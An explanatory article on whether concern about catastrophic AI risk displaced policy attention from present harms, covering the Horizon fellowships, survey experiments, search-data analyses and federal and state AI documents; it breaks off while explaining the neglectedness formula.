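# How AI safety advocates answer the charge that catastrophic risk displaced present harms

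## What is the charge that catastrophic-risk staff skewed government agendas?

Some researchers and campaigners who work on the present harms of artificial intelligence argue that work on catastrophic risk took government attention, money or law-making time away from their problems, a claim known here as the displacement charge. Present harms are those that deployed AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans, loss of privacy, fraud and deepfakes. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale. The charge reached a wide readership through Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that a philanthropy concerned with catastrophic AI risk was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

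Catastrophe could come from misuse, loss of control or accidents. Misuse means a person or group deliberately using an AI system to do harm, for example to design a biological weapon. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot correct. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. People on both sides blur these terms, but the differences matter. A critic who mocks "Terminator" scenarios is talking about loss of control and extinction, while a Senate aide who works on biosecurity may be dealing with a disaster that would come nowhere near causing extinction.

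### Who works on what

Research on present harms is mostly called AI ethics. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to engineering and computing ethics and list its main concerns as bias and discrimination, transparency, power and inequality. Philosophers, sociologists, economists and information scientists work in it. In Washington, groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League press many of the same issues.

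Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans at every cognitive task. The institute turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005, after its staff came to think it could cause enormous harm, up to human extinction. At Oxford, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute studied existential risks of all kinds from 2003. Work on catastrophic AI risk later drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how a donation or a career can do the most good.

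Campos and Schiff admit that this two-way split oversimplifies, since both communities care about privacy, manipulation, misinformation, job losses and independent auditing. They also note that the ethics community was unusually successful, for a young field, at getting governments' attention, as official AI strategies very commonly contain large sections on ethics. But those sections aren't legally binding, and the critics of 2023 were worried about laws.

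### What Politico found

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for a first class of technology fellows and incubated the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs the programme. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government, so a senator could take on a Horizon fellow without paying for one.

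By October 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed that companies should need a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Bordelon also found current or former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at think tanks including the RAND Corporation, which Open Philanthropy also funded directly.

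The fellows' actual work is less clear. An Open Philanthropy web page said they would help draft legislation, and photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. But Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. The most direct lobbying described in the investigation came from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who drafted a licensing proposal and claimed in April 2023 to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties.

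Bordelon showed that the fellows were very well placed, but did not identify any bill on discrimination or privacy that failed because of them. Some of the later coverage went further than the evidence. Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy in Fortune as "covertly" wielding influence, although Bordelon had taken a number of the placements from Horizon's own website.

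### The objections, and the "one shot" argument

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had attended the Senate forum, feared that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Raji also expected this focus to produce bad policy. On this view, licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could cope with the requirements. This second objection concerns the quality of catastrophic-risk policy, so it would apply even if Congress had unlimited time for other issues.

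Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the cataclysmic scenarios speculative science fiction and asked how likely anyone really thought they were. Venkatasubramanian also said the two agendas have to compete because Congress has a very short attention span for technology, and described a sense in Washington that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention."

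The argument is roughly that Congress will take up AI once, briefly, and that whatever it leaves out will wait for years. Because the people worried about catastrophe have more staff near the members who decide what to include, the argument goes, present harms get left out even if nobody involved objects to addressing them. The argument doesn't assume bad faith, which makes it better than most others in the 2023 debate.

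Either side can also use the argument about Congress's short attention span. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is the larger danger can accept that argument and conclude that Congress should use its one chance to act on biosecurity. Limited time puts the two agendas in competition, but it isn't a reason to prefer either one.

The premise has not held up well, since members of Congress were still writing AI bills three years later. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign ...*, reported that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. In July Moran co-sponsored another, which would require leading AI firms to keep the ability to shut their models down. A critic could fairly reply that both bills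 are about catastrophic risk, so the additional chances to legislate went to the same agenda.

### Three versions of the charge, and a separate complaint

Critics tend to run three claims together, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The claim about public attention is that talk of extinction pushed present harms out of the news and out of people's minds. Researchers can test this with surveys, experiments and counts of news coverage, but not with a list of the offices where Horizon's fellows worked.

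The funding claim is that grants for catastrophic risk took money that present-harms groups would otherwise have received. Raji told Politico that the loose alliance of civil-society groups, which had just held its own briefing on Capitol Hill, was far outmatched by the effective altruists' money and organisation. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the groups lost funding. Moskovitz's money displaced theirs only if he, or donors who followed his lead, would otherwise have spent it on present harms. The way to check is to look at foundation budgets over several years.

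Another version of the charge concerns law-making time, which includes hearings, staff hours and room in a bill. To support it, a critic would want to find a measure on discrimination or privacy that stalled because legislators had turned to frontier models. Politico's findings and the "one shot" argument both belong to this version. Law-making time is also what a fellowship could most plausibly affect, since it includes the fellow's own working hours.

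A separate complaint concerned conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy, the fellows' funder, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its own Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

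Stretton's complaint about conflicts of interest could be right even if the displacement charge is wrong. A fellow whose funder has a conflict might spend the whole year on privacy law, while a donor with no stake in any AI company could still shift the Senate's attention to pandemics. The two complaints overlap on licensing, where critics suspected that a safety rule would also protect companies close to the funder. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, answered that rules for frontier models would impose costs specifically on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller rivals. He also denied that money motivated the funders, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Venkatasubramanian was unpersuaded and thought that limits on who may build "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies.

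### The first replies

Open Philanthropy and Horizon mostly denied steering anyone. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that it funded many people in AI policy who did not share its worries about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its analysis.

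In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, which is in some tension with the denial about screening. In the same document, it said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document therefore hardly proves that candidates were screened for their views, but it does suggest what kind of fellows the funder hoped to get.

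Zwetsloot gave a fuller defence in an interview that November, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly virtually, and then talk to possible hosts. Once a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000. The fellow and the host decide what the work will be, and Horizon says it turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to obtain specific policy outcomes. When the interviewer asked whether Open Philanthropy's views biased the fellows against short-term needs, Zwetsloot said that the relationship had been hands-off from the beginning and that Horizon gave fellows no policy positions. According to the interview, the fellows' subjects included auditing AI tools for equity, which is work on present harms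 and supports the defence better than his answer does.

Still, a fellowship can shift an office's agenda even if nobody directs the fellows' work. If people who fear catastrophe are more likely to apply, or if donors pay for biosecurity specialists and not for civil-rights lawyers, then offices will do more on the subjects where they have free experts. A breakdown of what all the fellows worked on would do much to settle whether this happened, but neither Politico nor The Chronicle of Philanthropy published one.

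Zwetsloot also told Politico that government offices need their own technical experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. Offices did lack such experts, and still do. In October 2026, Irwin found that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Like Horizon, TechCongress, an older fellowship that Levine and Zwetsloot had both pointed to, is helping to fill the gap. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists the fellowship placed in Congress for 2026.

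In the answers Politico printed, none of the three organisations made a case for prioritising catastrophic risk. None argued, for example, that it deserved the extra staff because so few people were working on it. Hiday came closest by saying that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects.

### What later reporting found

Two years later, Robert Schmad's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (Washington Examiner, 2025) reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House and think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

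Schmad followed one policy, export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. One fellow had worked in support of the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to continue working in government. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, which would give American buyers priority for top chips. His office did not respond when Schmad asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. A source close to Horizon said that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and that some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

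This is more specific than anything Politico reported about the fellows' work, and it makes influence on policy easier to believe. But it is weak evidence of displacement, because Schmad names no present-harms measure that lost out, and export controls compete for time with trade and defence business at least as much as with rules on biased hiring software. The article also includes Stretton's criticism, in the same words Politico printed in 2023.

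It also remains hard to tell who funds Horizon. Zwetsloot had described Open Philanthropy as one funder among several, yet Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. The tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show grants of $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both pass on gifts from donors whom the filings need not name, so the filings fall well short of the disclosure Skaggs asked for. The Horizon Fellowship continues, and took applications until August 2026 for fellows who will start work in 2027.

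By September 2026 the loudest attacks on the network were coming from opponents of AI regulation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) described several Trump administration officials denouncing effective altruism as part of their case against regulating AI. In the same weeks, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) relayed accusations of a coordinated "doomerism" campaign, and *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) revived the conflict-of-interest complaint. Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to regulate the AI systems already in use, whereas the administration opposes AI regulation. Both can point to the same donors, so proof that the network is large and well connected does little by itself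 to support the displacement charge.

Safety advocates now defend the priority given to catastrophic risk with three arguments. The first is that present harms already had laws, agencies and foundation money while catastrophic risk had almost none, so an extra dollar or worker was likely to do more good there. The second is that transparency rules and evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, serve both agendas. The third is that the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks is a concrete danger, whatever one thinks of the more speculative scenarios.

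## Has concern about catastrophic risk crowded out present harms?

None of these arguments settles whether any displacement took place. It did only if present harms would have received more attention, money or legislative time had fewer people been talking about catastrophe. In 2023 critics were sure that they would have and safety advocates were about as sure that they wouldn't, but hardly anyone on either side had looked at data.

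The most complete account of how displacement might work is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues. The four AI researchers, three academics in Montreal and a vice president at Google, were responding to a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

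The essay starts from the premise that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so much, and funders have to choose. Attention is also limited, and it tends to bunch on one subject at a time because people take cues from each other about what to attend to. So if extinction becomes a global priority, the researchers expect it to take attention and money from work on privacy, biased decisions, the effects on workers and similar problems. They also expect worse rules. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might help contain a rogue system but could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

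Richards and colleagues add that putting existential risk first may hinder work on known harms, but not the other way around. Finite attention doesn't support this asymmetry, because attention to either problem leaves less for the other. The "one shot" argument about Congress also applies in both directions. The asymmetry follows only if extinction by a rogue AI is so unlikely that ignoring it does almost no harm. They do believe that, but then the argument is about the size of the risk. Their criticism also doesn't cover all catastrophic risk. They accept that people could cause mass death by misusing ordinary AI, so even on their view, a Senate aide who works on biosecurity isn't obviously a distraction.

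Safety advocates who dispute the charge accept that attention is finite but deny that AI gets a fixed share of it. An editor may drop a story about house prices to run one about extinction risk from AI, then commission another on facial recognition because readers have become interested in AI. Coverage of both AI topics then grows at the expense of an unrelated one. Advocates sometimes compare this to coverage of the police, saying that nobody complains that reports of incompetent officers distract from reports of corrupt ones.

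The comparison works only for people who think both problems are real. Someone who thinks rogue superintelligence is no more real than demonic possession will see every headline about it as a waste, and will reasonably want to say so. The two effects could also differ between institutions. A newspaper can double its AI coverage in a week, but a congressional committee has limited days for working on bills and can't easily add more.

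### What headlines did to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of the claim about public attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

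In each experiment, one group read five headlines about existential risk, along with their opening lines. Another group read about present harms, which the researchers call immediate risks, and another read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

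Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. Study 1, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, measured "capability", defined as how likely people thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. The researchers came to suspect that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 that May, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, they asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 in June used all three measures with 4,800 Americans.

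The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk. A P value is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance, they also report P values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
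| Existential risk: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Existential risk: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Existential risk: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
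| Present harms: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. When they changed people's worry about present harms, they mostly increased it. Participants in Study 3 also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, and as roughly equal in impact.

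The awkward result is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. The displacement charge predicts this, though the adjusted P value missed the usual 0.05 threshold by 0.001. Study 3 found a small rise, with a 95 per cent interval, estimated from its P value, of about −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans. Half the people in Study 2 were British, but nobody in Study 3 was, so there could be a British effect that Study 3 couldn't detect, despite being larger. With 69 hypotheses, chance seems a more likely explanation for the fall. Still, the paper's title is a bit stronger than its conclusion that there's no consistent evidence of distraction.

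A more serious limitation is that participants can give both bias and extinction a nine, whereas a senator who holds a hearing on one has less time for the other. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank the risks, which comes closer to testing how they prioritize one over another, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. The ratings also record what people thought just after reading five headlines, so they don't measure the effect of years of coverage.

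### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported", relying a good deal on Erich Grunewald's December 2023 analysis. Neither source is neutral. Grunewald works in AI governance and admits he is closer to the safety camp, and Risto Uuk is at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the largest models. But Grunewald looked for evidence at a time when almost everyone else was making assertions without it.

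Grunewald used five kinds of evidence and thought each was weak alone: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to ethics organisations, and the parallel with environmentalism. The analysis of searches was the most elaborate. Interest in extinction and interest in algorithmic bias could rise together simply because ChatGPT made people curious about AI, so a correlation alone would be weak evidence that one affects the other. Grunewald's causal model therefore assumes that general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in the ethics topic, and it estimates the effect of interest in existential risk after accounting for general interest. It also assumes that the other influences on the searches are independent.

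Of the 14 topics, people and organisations in the model, ten had estimates indistinguishable from zero and two had positive estimates. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI hype, and of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League.

The other two estimates were negative, at −0.3 for copyright (95 per cent interval −0.44 to −0.10) and −0.1 for "AI ethics" (−0.24 to −0.02). Grunewald named only copyright as a possible exception to the finding of no displacement, and pointed out that most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI. The "AI ethics" estimate is harder to dismiss because the phrase is the name of the field that was supposedly displaced. But the estimate is small, and searches for "AI ethics" were a standard deviation higher after the wave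 of extinction coverage in spring 2023 than in the months before it, so any displacement only slightly slowed their rise.

It is unclear how far these results can be trusted. Grunewald wrote that the causal model was not accurate because it was surely missing other influences. One check was whether interest in existential risk increased searches for well-known safety researchers, as it ought to. The estimates were positive for most of them but negative for Paul Christiano. That error, in a case where the right answer is fairly obvious, is as large as the whole "AI ethics" effect.

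The follower counts support the same conclusion as most of the searches. Ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, and Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, saw sudden jumps. That may partly be because journalists writing about extinction wanted a critic to quote, in which case attention to extinction would have increased attention to present harms.

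On funding, Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three ethics organisations. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. MacArthur's support for AI for the People rose from $200,000 to $350,000, each time for two years. Grunewald warned that grants take months to arrange and that MacArthur may have awarded its money before the extinction headlines. The grants therefore rule out little more than a sudden collapse in funding, and they can't show what Ford would have given if there had been less talk of extinction.

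Environmentalism is an ambiguous parallel. Safety advocates like to say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing. Grunewald thought some conservationists do complain about this, and noted that air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide but gets far less attention than climate change. Whether one cause takes attention from another varies from case to case. Grunewald ultimately doubted that the question was worth pursuing, since people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. That is true of the dispute between the two camps, but legislators who take both kinds of risk seriously still have to divide their time between them.

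Other evidence on public attention suggests that there was less talk of extinction to displace present harms than the 2023 debate implied. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish debate articles, found a growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, the period when extinction is said to have displaced them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

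Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. The researchers concluded that campaigners should talk about present harms, even though their own aim is more public pressure to reduce catastrophic risk. If they are right, catastrophic-risk campaigns would gain more by drawing on public anger about present harms than by competing with it.

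### The order, the summit and the roadmap

Critics like Raji and Venkatasubramanian were worried about the effect on Congress, not on public opinion. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known sceptic of AI hype, drew the same distinction when Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out. He said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument had two versions, one about individuals' opinions and one about the coalitions that influence policy, and that neither had been borne out. He argued that since the 2023 executive order, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other while mostly refusing to work together.

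President Biden signed that order on 30 October 2023, at the height of the argument. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Agencies also had to study how AI might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to write standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

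A separate section of the order dealt with equity and civil rights. The Justice Department had to report on the use of AI in policing, sentencing and parole. The Labor Department had to write guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department had to write guidance on software that screens tenants. Other sections covered workers, consumers and privacy. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical existential harms diverts legislative attention, yet she welcomed the order as comprehensive.

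The range of harms the order covers is therefore evidence against displacement, but its legal force is more mixed. It gave developers of the largest models a new duty to report, while most of its civil-rights section told agencies to study, coordinate or issue guidance. A critic could say that the order addressed catastrophic risk with rules and discrimination with reports. However, the order also led the White House budget office, in March 2024, to require federal agencies to test AI that affects people's rights and to stop using systems that failed to meet its standards. Employers and landlords were also already subject to civil-rights law, so guidance on how that law applied to AI mattered more than it may seem.

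Donald Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending its provisions on both catastrophic risk and present harms. His administration wanted less regulation of either kind. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the administration as treating Biden's AI policies in general as barriers to innovation.

The critics have better evidence in the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with matters close to catastrophic risk, such as misuse and loss of control, and the other covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. More than a hundred civil-society groups and experts called the summit a missed opportunity in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and complained that it had left out the communities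 and workers most affected by AI.

The organisers had explained the choice in advance, saying that they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation but thought existing international processes and each country's own laws were the best place to deal with them. Swoboda and colleagues defend this by comparing it to climate summits, where nobody expects much discussion of local air pollution. Whether the defence works depends on what those other processes went on to do. Internationally, they produced the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which Britain signed. It's also doubtful that a summit on discrimination would have taken this one's place. Quite possibly there would have been no summit at all, in which case present harms lost only a share of the publicity.

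Some critics objected less to the agenda than to the word "safety". In a speech in London during the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must address the full spectrum of AI risk, including threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), policy director at Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, noted that many people applauded this. But Chen complained that the speech still tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI".

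*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, explains why the label might matter. If officials take "AI safety" to mean only preventing catastrophes, they will consult experts on catastrophes and unintentionally leave out people who know about present harms. This is a more plausible route to displacement than the headlines are, but it is so far a thought experiment, and Harris's speech shows that an official can also use the label broadly.

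In May 2024 Chuck Schumer and the three lieutenants who had each hosted a Horizon fellow published a roadmap for AI legislation, based on nine closed forums held the previous autumn. The roadmap is the closest thing to a direct test, because if the network had captured the Senate's agenda, the roadmap should reflect that.

In their 2024 AI roadmap, a bipartisan group of senators addressed both catastrophic risk and present harms. They asked committees to work out when the government should require tests of powerful models before release, and they discussed biological threats. They also backed a comprehensive privacy law and asked committees to look for gaps in how existing law dealt with bias. On both subjects, they mostly used words like "consider" and "explore". They were firmer about funding, calling for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development.

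Civil-society groups attacked the roadmap almost immediately. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and about a dozen allies published a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They complained that industry had dominated the forums and that the senators were proposing large public subsidies without enforceable rules to match. By their account, present harms had lost out mainly to companies and the promise of economic growth. Many people who worry about catastrophe would have agreed with that complaint.

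Frontier AI had no visible part in the dispute over the American Privacy Rights Act, the most obvious example of a bill it might have displaced. The House sponsors of the bipartisan draft, released in April 2024, removed its civil-rights provisions that June and lost the support of dozens of advocacy groups as a result. They then cancelled the committee vote after Republican leaders came out against the bill. The dispute was about business costs, the right to sue and state laws, as disputes over federal privacy bills have been for years.

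R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) reports that by the middle of 2025 the race with China had become the dominant concern about AI in Congress, and that the power of states to regulate was a major point of dispute. R Street is a free-market think tank, and its analyst was describing hearings at which he had testified, so this is one participant's impression. But it fits with the roadmap and with the fate of the executive order. Any explanation of why present harms got less time has to consider concern about competitiveness as well as concern about catastrophic risk.

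### What would show displacement inside a legislature

Swoboda and colleagues answer the charge about legislatures with examples. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They take this as a sign that politicians can attend to present problems while looking critically at proposals about future ones. This refutes the crude claim that legislators deal only with the future, but it doesn't show whether there would otherwise have been more bills on present harms, which is what displacement means.

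A proper test would compare offices. Suppose a researcher counted each congressional office's work on present harms, such as bills, letters to agencies and questions in hearings, before and after it took on a fellow. The estimate would be

effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

where *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the average counts before and after in offices with fellows, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the counts over the same periods in similar offices without them. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected everyone, such as the arrival of ChatGPT or a new majority. A clearly negative result would be evidence of displacement.

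It matters that these are counts and not shares, because a share can fall without any displacement. If an office writes two privacy bills a year, then hires a fellow and writes the same two plus one on biosecurity, privacy falls from all of its AI work to two-thirds, but the office writes as many privacy bills as before. The researcher would also want interviews and drafts showing that staff had dropped a particular measure for lack of time, since a statistical gap could have other causes. For example, an office that seeks out a biosecurity fellow may already have been losing interest in privacy.

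Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind in 2025 or 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, says that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against individuals being distracted, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Researchers have published counts of what governments wrote about.

The largest study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), used an AI model to classify 684 federal documents on AI, proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. One document can count towards several risks.

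| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

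Loss of control, the scenario critics mocked most, appears in fewer than 6 per cent of the documents, so it can't have taken up much drafting time. Misuse could more plausibly have drawn attention away from present harms, since more documents mention it than mention discrimination, though a little over two-fifths of each group go into detail. The critics have a point about the topics at the bottom of the table. Inequality, the environment and corporate power are central concerns of AI ethics, and federal drafters have almost ignored them.

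These totals can't show why. They pool six years, so they can't show whether work on discrimination slowed when interest in catastrophic risk rose in 2023. A minor clause counts as much as a major executive order. Hung and colleagues also left out general laws that apply to AI but don't mention it, and those laws provide much of the protection against discrimination.

The pattern is more lopsided in the states. Migineishvili and colleagues read the reports of 18 state committees on AI, all but one of them from 2023 or later, when extinction was most in the news. Eleven discussed unfair discrimination, and nine discussed systems that work worse for some groups than for others. Only three brought up cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The extinction debate didn't keep these committees from writing about bias, whatever its effect in Washington. The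 committees consistently gave AI's benefits more space than its risks. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups.

State committees are an imperfect guide to Congress, where the fellows and the catastrophic-risk lobbyists are. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 at which the conversation turned to existential fears. In the same session, members raised concerns about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and about AI-made pornography that uses real people's likenesses. One AI worry seems to have prompted others, as the counter-argument predicts, but members can raise a subject at a roundtable far more easily than they can get it into a bill.

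Comparing the offices would not be especially hard. Bills and hearing transcripts are public, and Horizon's staff presumably know which offices talked to fellows but ended up without one. Those offices would make a much better comparison group than Congress at large, because they wanted the same kind of help.

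## What does it mean to call catastrophic risk neglected?

Even if a comparison of the offices showed that those with fellows worked a little less on privacy, a safety advocate could still defend the fellowships by arguing that an hour spent on catastrophic risk does more good than the hour it replaced. The claim that catastrophic risk was neglected comes from effective altruists' standard way of comparing how much good different work does.

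Neglectedness is how few resources a problem gets relative to its size. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so the fewer resources a problem gets, the more an extra dollar or worker should achieve. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits Holden Karnofsky with combining neglectedness with two other factors around 2013, at the project that became Open Philanthropy. It also credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with turning the three into a formula in late 2014. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives a fuller guide for people deciding what to work on in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

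### The formula and an example

The good that an extra dollar does is the product of three ratios:

- scale = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the ratios cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. A separate ratio covers a problem's size, so the neglectedness ratio depends only on how many resources the problem already gets.

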